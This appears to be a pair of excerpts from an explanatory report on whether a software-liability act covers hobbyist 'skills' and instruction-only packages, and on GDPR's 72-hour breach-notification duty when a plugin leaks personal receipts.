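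Many packages in public registries may fall outside the act. It does not apply to software that people share outside commercial activity, which would exclude most hobbyists' skills. It also defines software as computer code, so it is doubtful whether a skill that contains only English instructions counts. Even where the act applies, a publisher who deliberately made a package harmful is unlikely to report it.

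The firm may itself have to report a leak under data-protection law. If it is subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and a plugin leaks receipts with people's names on them, the firm must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put those people at risk.
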